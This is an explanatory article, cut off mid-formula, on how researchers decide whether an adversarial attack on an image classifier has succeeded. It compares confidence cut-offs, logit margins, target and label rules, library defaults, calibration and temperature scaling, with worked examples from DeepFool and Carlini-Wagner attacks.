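# Counting successful adversarial examples: confidence cut-offs, fooling rates and confidence distributions

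## What a classifier returns and what an attack on it tries to change

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. Researchers compare attacks, and defences against them, largely by counting how many of the attacked images the classifier mislabels, but they do not all use the same rule for what counts as a success.

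In *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) ran DeepFool on a photograph of a goose from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter its label. Here the change was 0.23 percent of the largest one possible, and afterwards the classifier gave "albatross" 48.57 percent and "goose" 48.51 percent. The top label is now wrong, but it leads by only 0.06 percentage points. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on whether the attack only has to change the label or has to make the classifier confident in the wrong one. Choosing between these criteria requires knowing what the two percentages are and why DeepFool left them so close.

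### From scores to confidences

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, which the literature calls a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidences:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its confidence. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that researchers treat the result as a probability distribution. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that a class with a confidence of 0.7 is correct seven times in ten. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use "confidence value" for the logit, but below, confidence always means the softmax output.

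Suppose a toy classifier has three classes: goose, albatross and mongoose. An untouched photograph gets the logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the first row below. The other two rows show the same photograph after a gentle attack and after a hard one.

| Toy photograph | Logits (goose, albatross, mongoose) | Confidences | Predicted class |
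|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2, 1, −1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | Goose |
| Pushed just far enough | 1.50, 1.51, −1 | 47.8%, 48.3%, 3.9% | Albatross |
| Pushed hard | 0, 5, −1 | 0.7%, 99.1%, 0.2% | Albatross |

The predicted class, or top-1 class, is the class with the highest confidence. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the highest logit. The ratio between two confidences depends only on the difference between their logits, and in the published goose photograph that difference is about 0.0012.

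Confidence also depends on the overall scale of the logits, but the label does not. Halving all three logits of the untouched photograph leaves goose as the top label but lowers its confidence from 70.5 to 54.7 percent. Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, rescales logits in a similar way by dividing them by a constant during training. A confidence cut-off can therefore give different results for two classifiers that agree on every label.

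Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each predicted class. A decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. The two leading classes have equal logits there, and so equal confidences. They split evenly whatever confidence the other classes leave, so neither can exceed 50 percent. In the goose photograph, the other 998 classes have a combined confidence of 2.92 percent, so an exact tie would put each of the two bird classes at 48.54 percent. The altered image is 0.03 of a percentage point past the tie.

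### What the attacker is allowed to do

An attack starts from an unaltered picture, called the source image, and adds a perturbation, which is a set of changes to its pixel values. The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation the test allows, by a chosen measure of size. Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used measures. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value, so every value may change by up to the limit. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

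The attacker's goal varies too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong class the classifier should return (the target class), from untargeted ones, in which any wrong class will do. DeepFool in its original form is untargeted, and the result was an albatross because that was the class boundary it reached.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, sometimes much harder. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, succeeded on fewer than 3 percent of images in every setting. A version with ten smaller steps did very well. The choice of target also matters. Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. For the last two on ImageNet, they sampled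 100 classes to save time. A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator chose the target.

An evaluator can count an attack as successful even if it doesn't reach the class it was aiming for. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lets an attack aim for a chosen class but accepts any misclassification it produces on the way. The search is targeted but the scoring is untargeted, so a reader who sees only the word "targeted" could easily misread the result.

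Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each source image. A universal perturbation is a single small pattern that causes a classifier to mislabel most images when added to them. An adversarial patch changes only one small area of an image, and an attacker can place the patch in a real scene.

### Stopping at the boundary or spending the budget

Cinà and colleagues describe an attack as a search with two conflicting aims, a small perturbation and a confident misclassification. Minimal attacks, usually called minimum-norm attacks, search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Full-budget attacks fix the size of the change in advance and search for the worst error within that limit. This division is as old as adversarial examples in deep networks. NIST traces it to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues minimised the perturbation and, independently, Biggio and colleagues sought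 adversarial examples of maximum confidence.

DeepFool belongs to the minimal family. At each step it treats the logits as if they were linear functions of the pixels. For every class $k$ other than the original class $o$ it then estimates the distance to the boundary between them:

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_o(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_o(x) \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the rate at which that gap can close as the image moves. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance, moves the image that far and checks the label. It repeats these steps from each new position until the label changes.

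The search sometimes ends exactly on the boundary, where the two classes have equal scores. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore enlarges the final perturbation by 2 percent to move the image across. On a linear classifier, the wrong class then leads by 2 percent of the right class's original lead. If goose began 5 logits ahead, albatross would finish 0.1 ahead, and their combined probability would be split roughly 52 to 48 in favour of albatross. The albatross's low confidence is therefore not peculiar to one photograph. Labib and colleagues, while developing their own version of DeepFool, also found that the confidence of the altered image was often very low.

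Full-budget attacks do not stop when the image crosses the decision boundary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which finds the direction that increases the classifier's loss for each pixel value and moves every value by the whole budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent, a later attack, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in a given class. A targeted attack lowers this loss for the target class, and the loss keeps falling as confidence in the target rises from 50 percent to 90 and then to 99. An untargeted attack lowers confidence in the right class instead, and the lost confidence may go to one wrong class or spread over several.

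With a perturbation limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues caused a simple softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 percent. A maxout network, which is a deeper model, misclassified 89.4 percent of them with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. In their best-known example, the attack changes a classifier's label for a picture of a panda to "gibbon". According to a reprint in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, the classifier's confidence was 57.7 percent for "panda" before the attack and 99.3 percent for "gibbon" after it.

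These numbers come from other images and networks, so they are not a controlled comparison with DeepFool. The MNIST budget is also large, at a quarter of the full brightness range, though Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the sizes of DeepFool and fast gradient sign perturbations on the same classifiers. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19 percent of the length of the image vector. For the fast gradient sign method, they chose the smallest budget that made the network misclassify 90 percent of the images, and the average perturbation was 4.7 percent, about 25 times as large.

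Still, an attack's name does not always indicate how confident the classifier will be afterward. A full-budget attack with a very tight budget may barely cross the boundary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports that some minimal attacks run a maximum-confidence attack at every step while adjusting the budget to shrink the change. An attacker can also make a minimal attack continue past the boundary. Labib and colleagues changed DeepFool's loop to continue until a chosen target ranks first and its confidence reaches a set floor. The classifier then labeled their goose image a mongoose with 95.10 percent confidence, with goose at 0.00.

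That second image needed a change of 1.57 percent, nearly seven times the first. The minimum confidence and the target class both changed, so the difference can't all be attributed to confidence. Getting a goose classified as a mongoose may take a larger change than getting it classified as an albatross, whatever the required confidence.

### What the evaluator has to decide

After the attack, the evaluator has a set of altered images and a list of confidences for each. Turning these into a result requires four choices. The first is whether an image counts as a success when any wrong class ranks first, or only when the target class does. The second is the cut-off, the minimum confidence, if any, that the wrong class must exceed. With the same attack and classifier, the goose photograph counts as a success under an untargeted rule with no cut-off, but not with a cut-off of 50 percent, because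 the wrong class's confidence is 1.43 points too low.

Success rates also differ in their denominators. Cinà and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of images in the whole test set, including those the classifier already got wrong. An attack that changes nothing therefore scores 20 percent against a classifier that is 80 percent accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* excludes the originally misclassified images, so the same attack would score zero.

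The last choice is whether to summarise the results as a single rate, a curve, an average confidence or the typical size of the perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test defences, recommends plotting the success rate against the budget. For attacks with no budget, it recommends reporting the size of the change instead of a success rate, which makes sense because an attack that may change the image without limit should succeed nearly every time. A single number can mislead even when every image behind it is scored correctly. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 measure. The success rate at one confidence cut-off is likewise one point on a curve, and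 two attacks that tie at one cut-off can differ widely at another.

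## Rules for deciding whether one image has succeeded

A success rule takes the classifier's output for one altered image and returns yes or no. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a Python package of attacks that lets the user choose the rule separately from the attack. The documentation for version 2 lists six ready-made rules, all of which take the logits for the altered image and the label of the unaltered one as inputs. Anything else that might matter, such as whether a person can still recognize the original object, has to be checked separately.

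In Foolbox, the user sets the rule for success before the search begins, and the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies it. A stricter rule therefore tends to produce a different image, with a larger change. If an evaluator instead makes the images under a loose rule and applies a confidence cut-off afterward, the result depends partly on where the attack stopped. For example, DeepFool's goose photograph fails a 50 percent cut-off because DeepFool stopped as soon as the label changed, and a slightly larger perturbation might well have passed.

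### Rules based on the original class

Under the simplest rule, an image succeeds if its predicted class differs from the original class, so the goose photograph passes even though albatross is only 0.06 points ahead. This rule is right for an attacker who wants any mistake, but too lenient for a targeted attack, because an image meant to be classified as mongoose also passes if it is classified as albatross. Foolbox breaks exact ties with NumPy's argmax function, which returns whichever tied class comes first in the list. The toy classifier lists goose first, so a tie between goose and albatross would count as a failure, whereas it would count as a success if albatross were listed first.

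A stricter version of the changed-label rule requires the original class to fall outside the top *k* classes. The two rules are the same when *k* = 1, and Foolbox's example uses *k* = 5. The stricter rule suits systems that return several guesses, and ImageNet researchers often score classifiers that way. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked has the correct class among its top five guesses 96 percent of the time. However, the rule depends only on rank. If the classifier gives albatross 99 percent and the original class, goose, is second with 0.3 percent, the attack fails at *k* = 5. A given *k* is also stricter on datasets with fewer classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so *k* = 5 requires the original class to drop into the bottom half.

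Foolbox also has a rule that accepts an image when the original class's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. On its own, this rule can accept an image whose label has not changed. If the toy classifier gives goose 40 percent, albatross 35 and mongoose 25, a 50 percent threshold would accept the image even though goose still ranks first. Foolbox's developers warn that this can happen unless the threshold is below 1 divided by the number of classes. The confidences add up to 1, so the highest can't be smaller than their average. On a 1,000-class model, the threshold would have to be under 0.1 percent, which would reject nearly every useful attack. The developers recommend combining the rule with one that checks the label, and Foolbox lets the user require an image to pass both.

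The rule makes more sense for a filter that rates each category separately. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.classification* (2019) contains the same six rules and adds one for a safe-search service, which rates an image from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in categories such as adult content and violence. By default, the attack succeeds if the adult rating is "unlikely" or lower. The service doesn't pick a winning class, so an attacker who wants to get past the filter cares only about that one rating.

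Under the last of these rules, an image succeeds if any class other than the original exceeds a chosen confidence. With a threshold of 50 percent, the goose photograph fails. So does an image with albatross at 30 percent, swan at 25, duck at 20 and goose at 5, even though the classifier no longer recognizes the goose. As with the changed-label rule, the attacker's target doesn't matter. Read literally, the definition also allows an image to pass while its original class still ranks first, if the threshold is below 50 percent. With a threshold of 40, for example, an image with goose at 48 percent and albatross at 44 would pass. Baidu's code prevents this by also requiring the top class to differ from the original.

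### Rules based on the target class

For a targeted attack, the basic rule is that the target class must be the predicted class. An image that meets this rule is a top-1 targeted success, whatever the target's confidence, which on a 1,000-class model could in theory be barely above 0.1 percent. An image fails if any other class outranks the target, even when the classifier is badly wrong. For example, if the attacker wanted a goose to be classified as a mongoose and the classifier is 85 percent confident in albatross, the targeted attack has failed, although the image would count as a success for an untargeted attack.

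The other target rule accepts an image if the target's confidence exceeds a chosen value, the minimum-confidence cut-off. The example in Foolbox's documentation sets the cut-off at 99 percent. If the cut-off is 50 percent or higher, a target that passes must also rank first, because two classes can't both have more than half the total confidence. With a lower cut-off, another class may rank above the target, and Foolbox's developers again advise adding a rule that checks the label. Baidu's code only compares the target's confidence with the cut-off, so a user who lowers the cut-off to 40 percent has to add the ranking check.

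The choice of label check also matters, because either the original class or a third class can outrank the target. The documentation warns only about the original class, a case the changed-label rule would catch. If the target is mongoose at 42 percent and albatross is at 45, the label has changed and the target has passed 40 percent, but the classifier predicts albatross. Only the target-predicted rule excludes this image.

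### The logit margin

Carlini and Wagner measure the target's lead in logits instead of setting a level of confidence. Their L2 attack minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$ on the altered image and $t$ is the target:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive when another class has the highest logit, zero at the decision boundary, and negative when the target has the highest. The penalty falls until the target leads by κ, then stays constant. Under the corresponding success rule, an image counts as successful if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks, which makes this the same as the target-predicted rule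 except for exact ties.

Some attack libraries call this setting "confidence", which can mislead users because κ in Carlini and Wagner's formula is a gap between logits. A gap of at least κ means that the target's confidence is at least $e^{\kappa}$ times its strongest rival's. Setting κ to 0.5 therefore requires the target to have about 1.65 times its strongest rival's confidence, not 50 percent confidence. A target with 10 percent would meet this requirement if its strongest rival had 6 percent.

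A margin does imply some minimum confidence, but it depends on the number of classes. The worst case is one in which all the other classes tie exactly κ behind the target. With $m$ classes, the target then has

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

On a 1,000-class model, a margin of 1 guarantees only 0.27 percent confidence, and guaranteeing 50 percent takes a margin of 6.9. Real classifiers rarely spread their confidence evenly across the other classes, so the actual confidence at a given margin will usually be much higher. Like a confidence cut-off, a margin above zero depends on the scale of the logits.

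Carlini and Wagner also tried using confidence to guide the attack. One of the seven penalties they compared was the amount by which the target class's confidence fell short of 50 percent. On MNIST, the attack using this penalty found an adversarial example for 55 to 71 percent of test cases with randomly chosen targets and 24 to 35 percent with the hardest targets, depending on how it kept pixel values within the valid range. A penalty based on the gap between logits succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by how the two quantities change along a straight path from the source image to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost steadily, but its confidence stays nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. The attack therefore needs a very large weight on the confidence penalty to make initial progress, but once confidence starts to climb, that weight makes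 the penalty far outweigh the goal of keeping the perturbation small. A 50 percent rule can still be a reasonable way to score the finished image.

They say that all seven penalties reach zero if and only if the target is the predicted class. The 50 percent penalty doesn't quite fit, because an image whose target ranks first with 23 percent confidence still has a penalty of 0.27.

Labib and colleagues added a minimum confidence percentage to DeepFool's loop. They describe their version as the first attack, to the best of their knowledge, that lets the user specify the confidence. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Carlini and Wagner had pointed out in 2016 that κ lets the user control confidence, and Baidu's 2019 code already included a target rule with an adjustable percentage.

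### Ten images under different rules

In this invented example, an attacker runs ten targeted attacks on a 1,000-class model and records the model's confidence in the target class and in the highest-scoring other class. The last column is the natural logarithm of the first confidence divided by the second, which equals the target's logit minus the other class's logit.

| Image | Target | Strongest rival | Target's lead in logits |
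|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1% | 4.57 |
| B | 88% | 5% | 2.87 |
| C | 71% | 12% | 1.78 |
| D | 56% | 30% | 0.62 |
| E | 49% | 47% | 0.04 |
| F | 41% | 22% | 0.62 |
| G | 35% | 10% | 1.25 |
| H | 23% | 6% | 1.34 |
| I | 44% | 48% (the original class) | −0.09 |
| J | 8% | 85% (a third class) | −2.36 |

Applying the rules to these images gives the following counts.

| Rule | Images accepted | Count |
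|---|---|---|
| Original class below 50% | All | 10 |
| Label changed | All except I | 9 |
| Target predicted | A to H | 8 |
| Target above 40%, no ranking check | A to F, and I | 7 |
| Target above 40% and predicted | A to F | 6 |
| Any wrong class above 50% | A to D, and J | 5 |
| Target at least 1 logit ahead | A, B, C, G, H | 5 |
| Target above 50% | A to D | 4 |

The top-*k* rule is missing because it needs the rank of the original class, and two confidences per image don't always reveal that.

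The success rate for the same ten attacks ranges from 40 to 100 percent, depending on the rule. Two of the higher counts wrongly include image I, which still has its original label. It passes the rule that the original class must be below 50 percent and the rule that the target must be above 40 percent. Image J is confidently misclassified, but not as the target class, so whether to count it depends on whether the attacker wanted any misclassification or the target class specifically.

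Most of the disagreement concerns E to H, where the target ranks first but has less than half of the total confidence. Under a 50 percent cut-off, these are low-confidence successes. In E, the target is almost tied with its nearest rival. In G, the target has 35 percent, its nearest rival has 10 percent, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 55 percent. Measured by its lead over the nearest rival, G is a clearer win than D, which passes the cut-off. D and F have almost the same lead, but only D passes. A confidence cut-off and a margin can therefore rank the same images differently, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

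### What has to be true of the source image

The counts above assume that each source image was suitable for the test. An evaluator normally requires that the classifier labelled the source image correctly, that the image did not already belong to the target class, and that a person still sees the original object in the altered image.

Running the classifier on the unaltered images shows which ones it already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner did this for ImageNet and kept 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, because including its mistakes would have made attacks on the easiest target look more effective than they were. For CIFAR-10 they took the first 1,000 test images, so any that the network already misclassified counted as successes for the easiest-target attack without being altered. Some of the random-noise attacks in the current version of Foolbox check by default whether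 the original image already satisfies the success rule.

Comparing the new label with the classifier's original prediction, instead of the true label, also avoids counting a success when the classifier was already wrong and the attack didn't change its answer. Holistic AI, a software library for assessing models, uses this comparison in one of its robustness measures. But if the classifier first labels a goose as an albatross and the attack changes the label to "goose", the attack counts as a success even though the new label is correct. The evaluator still has to remove the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

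Carlini and Wagner define a targeted attack as one whose target differs from the correct class. In one experiment, they started from blank images and searched for the smallest change that would make an MNIST classifier return each digit. The classifier already labelled the all-black image a 1 and the all-white image an 8, so those targets required no change. TextAttack, a library for attacking language classifiers, treats a targeted goal as complete if the target is the predicted class or if the true class is already the target. Counting the second case as a success would inflate the success rate. With ten equally common classes and one fixed target, a tenth of the inputs would count as successes before the attack had changed anything.

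### Whether a person still sees the original object

The third precondition is the hardest to check, because no success rule can measure human judgement. Evaluators usually assume that it holds if the perturbation is small. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that L0, L2 and L∞ distances reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person. They concede that no distance measure is perfect and leave finding a better one to future work.

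The assumption is safer for some attacks than for others. On ImageNet, their L∞ attack could obtain any label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. On MNIST, they judged by eye that almost all of their L2 examples were indistinguishable from the originals, with a few exceptions such as a 7 classified as a 6. The L0 changes were noticeable. Their main comparison counted an attack as successful if it reached the target "no matter how much change was required", so their 100 percent success rates don't measure whether people still see the original digit. Readers have to judge that from the average distances and the sample pictures.

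A more direct check is to show the altered images to people who have not seen the originals and ask what they show. This takes more work than computing a distance, but it matters most when the allowed change is large, since the attack may then make the image look like the target. An earlier attack on blank images did roughly that. Carlini and Wagner quote its creators as saying that people could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. If people also see a 3 in the picture, a classifier that labels it "3" has made no mistake. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack produced the target labels without creating a recognisable digit.

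Adversarial patches raise the same difficulty. Distance is little help, because the attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like. The patch can also hide the object. With the default settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, the attack trains the patch at random sizes from a tenth of the input size to the full input size, and a patch as large as the picture could completely cover the goose.

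Even a small patch is a doubtful success if it depicts the target class. Suppose the target is "toaster" and the patch is a photograph of a toaster beside the goose. The classifier labels the image "toaster" with high confidence, so the image passes every target rule, and a person can still see the goose. But ImageNet's single-label format allows only one answer when both objects are present, so the label "toaster" is little evidence about whether the classifier can recognise a goose. An evaluator can ask people what they see on the patch. The evaluator can also replace the patch with an ordinary photograph of the target class at the same size. If the photograph produces the target label as often as the patch does, the attack has added nothing.

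The evaluator should also score the image as it would be saved. Attacks often treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner count successes only after rounding. If rounding weakens the attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

### What libraries and benchmarks use by default

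Most of the common tools count any wrong label as a success and require no minimum confidence. In the older Foolbox, the fast gradient sign attack counts any changed label unless the user supplies another rule (*Gradient-based attacks* documentation). SecML-Torch, a library for testing the security of models, computes an untargeted success rate by default (*secmlt.metrics package*). TextAttack's untargeted goal also counts any changed class, though the user can instead require the model's score to fall below a set maximum.

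The default confidence margin for the Carlini–Wagner attack is zero in the current version of Foolbox, in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and in MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*, although this attack is the most obvious place for a confidence requirement. The last two also run it untargeted by default, although Carlini and Wagner designed it for targeted attacks. A paper that reports only that it used the attack "with default settings" may therefore have applied an easier test of success than the original paper did. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's basic patch attack on classifiers is an exception, since it is targeted by default, but RobustDPatch, a patch attack on object detectors in the same module, is not.

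Other defaults can affect whether an image passes a confidence cut-off. Foolbox keeps DeepFool's original overshoot of 2 percent, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 0.0001 percent. In the earlier linear example, goose starts 5 logits ahead. If classes other than goose and albatross hold 2 percent of the confidence at the end, albatross would have about 51.4 percent with Foolbox's default and 49.0 percent with the Toolbox's. Both images pass the changed-label rule, but only the Foolbox image passes a 50 percent cut-off.

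Benchmarks also tend to leave confidence out of the rule. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success as a wrong label within the perturbation budget. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers use incompatible measures, with some reporting the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median perturbation size. Some differences would remain even if researchers agreed on the rule. The team ran APGD, a refined form of projected gradient descent, from different libraries on CIFAR-10 and scored how close each version came to the best results from any tested attack. The AdvLib version scored 90.9 percent and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 26 percent. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

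## Why 50 percent is used as a cut-off

Evaluators who require a minimum confidence often choose 50 percent. Two arguments support this cut-off. The first is that a class with more than half of the total confidence must be the predicted class, though this only helps an evaluator who can't see which class ranked first. The second is the intuition that a classifier hasn't really recognised something unless it is more than 50 percent confident. This intuition treats confidence as the chance of being right, but measurements show that the two can differ greatly.

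### What a confidence above 50 percent proves

Suppose the target class has a confidence $p_t$ above 0.5. Softmax confidences are never negative and add up to 1, so all the other classes together have $1 - p_t$, which is less than 0.5. No single rival can have more than all the rivals combined. Therefore

$$p_i \le 1 - p_t < 0.5 < p_t \quad \text{for every class } i \ne t$$

and the target ranks first. The proof holds for any number of classes, any network and any attack.

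A cut-off below 50 percent doesn't guarantee that the target is the top class. If the target has 49 percent, another class could have 51, which is why Foolbox's advice is to add a label check for cut-offs below 50 percent. The target's confidence must also be above 50 percent, because at exactly 50 another class could tie with it.

The proof only works if the confidences add up to 1. Some classifiers score each class separately as a yes-or-no question, so one photograph can be tagged both "goose" and "lake". Such a classifier could give mongoose 0.6 and goose 0.9, so a confidence above 0.5 would not guarantee that a class ranks first.

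A target class with confidence above 50 percent must rank first, but it can also rank first with lower confidence. Counting the targets above 50 percent therefore gives a lower bound on the number of top-1 targeted successes, because the count can miss some successes but can't include any failures. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, read their plot of target confidences this way, although each value in it is an average over 100 images.

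### How little confidence a winning class needs

With $K$ classes, the average confidence is $1/K$, so the highest confidence must be at least $1/K$. When all the classes are nearly tied, the predicted class has barely more than that. A 50 percent cut-off rejects every prediction whose highest confidence is below 50 percent.

The habit of using 50 percent as a cut-off may come from two-class problems. With two classes, the predicted class always has more than 50 percent confidence, so 50 percent is the decision boundary and the cut-off discards no successes. With three classes, a class can win with 34 percent, so 50 percent is no longer the decision boundary.

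The target class is guaranteed at least 50 percent confidence when its logit exceeds every other class's by at least $\ln(K-1)$, the margin at which the worst-case formula given earlier for Carlini and Wagner's margin equals one half. Each of the $K-1$ other classes then has at most $1/(K-1)$ of the target's confidence, so their combined confidence can't exceed the target's.

| Number of classes | Lowest possible winning confidence (just above) | Lead in logits that guarantees 50% |
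|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 |

The last column covers the worst case, in which every rival ties for second place. If four rivals tie and the rest have almost no probability, a lead of about 1.4 is enough to reach 50 percent, even on a 1,000-class model.

Confidence can also be converted into a minimum lead in logits. If the target has confidence $p$, its strongest rival has at most $1-p$, so the target leads by at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This minimum is 2.2 logits at 90 percent confidence and zero at 50 percent. On a 1,000-class model, a target at 50 percent could be anywhere from level with its nearest rival to 6.9 logits ahead.

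### Whether 50 percent marks a reliable answer

Labib and colleagues chose 50 percent on intuition alone. They first ran their version of DeepFool with no minimum confidence, then set the minimum to 50 percent because anything above that is "intuitively an acceptable confidence for reliable classification". They later raised it in steps of 20 points, which they describe as arbitrary. They did not need the arithmetic argument, because their attack's loop already checks separately that the target is the predicted class.

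Whether confidence tracks reliability is something researchers can measure. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, they use the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

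$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 5 percent means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, 50 percent isn't a natural standard of reliability. Such a classifier is wrong half the time at that confidence, which few people would call reliable. But 40 percent confidence may be very informative when there are 1,000 classes.

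Real networks are often poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They trace this partly to the training loss, though they say they can't establish the cause. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident about them. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the network was overfitting to the loss, so its labels improved but its confidences became less trustworthy.

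Calibration also depends on which images the evaluator uses. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, a 2020 paper, reports a network with an ECE of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 test images. When half of the images came from an unrelated collection, the same network's ECE rose to 24.2. A network trained on such a mixture had a lower ECE on the mixture (6.6) than on CIFAR-10 alone (20.0).

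Adversarial images are a more extreme change, because the predicted label is wrong whenever the attack reaches its target and a person still sees the original object. A classifier calibrated on such images would have to give every prediction zero confidence. Target confidences of 49, 51 and 99 percent are therefore equally unreliable. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent and found that the networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

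A 50 percent cut-off may still make sense if the people using the classifier act only on answers above that level of confidence. That depends on how the particular system is used, which would have to be checked.

### How temperature changes confidence but not the label

The scale of a classifier's logits is partly arbitrary, and people often adjust it after training. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend for improving calibration, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

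$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers usually choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images the network has not trained on. A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes an underconfident classifier more confident.

Suppose an attack on the toy classifier produces logits of 2 for the target, mongoose, 1 for goose and 0 for albatross.

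| Temperature | Mongoose | Goose | Albatross | Predicted class | Mongoose above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | Mongoose | Yes |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | Mongoose | Yes |
| 3 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% | Mongoose | No |

Mongoose is the top label at every temperature, but its confidence falls below 50 percent when the temperature rises above about 2.08. If every attacked image had these logits, a 50 percent cut-off would give a success rate of 100 percent at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 3, even though the images and predicted labels would be identical.

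The example generalises. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain. The confidences approach an even split among the classes as the temperature rises, and the confidence in the top class approaches 100 percent as it falls towards zero. So with three or more classes and no tie for first place, some temperatures put the top class above a 50 percent cut-off and others put it below. Mattei and Loureiro also show that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label.

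An evaluator can rescale published results without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro point out that raising each confidence to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. In the DeepFool goose photograph, albatross narrowly missed the 50 percent cut-off. At a temperature of one third, the evaluator cubes each confidence, and albatross rises to about 50.1 percent however the other 998 classes divide their share. The image now passes the cut-off, although albatross is still barely ahead.

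Changing the temperature doesn't make a classifier any harder to attack. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show this for Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes. If the limit is $L$ and the correct class leads its strongest rival by $z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j$, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

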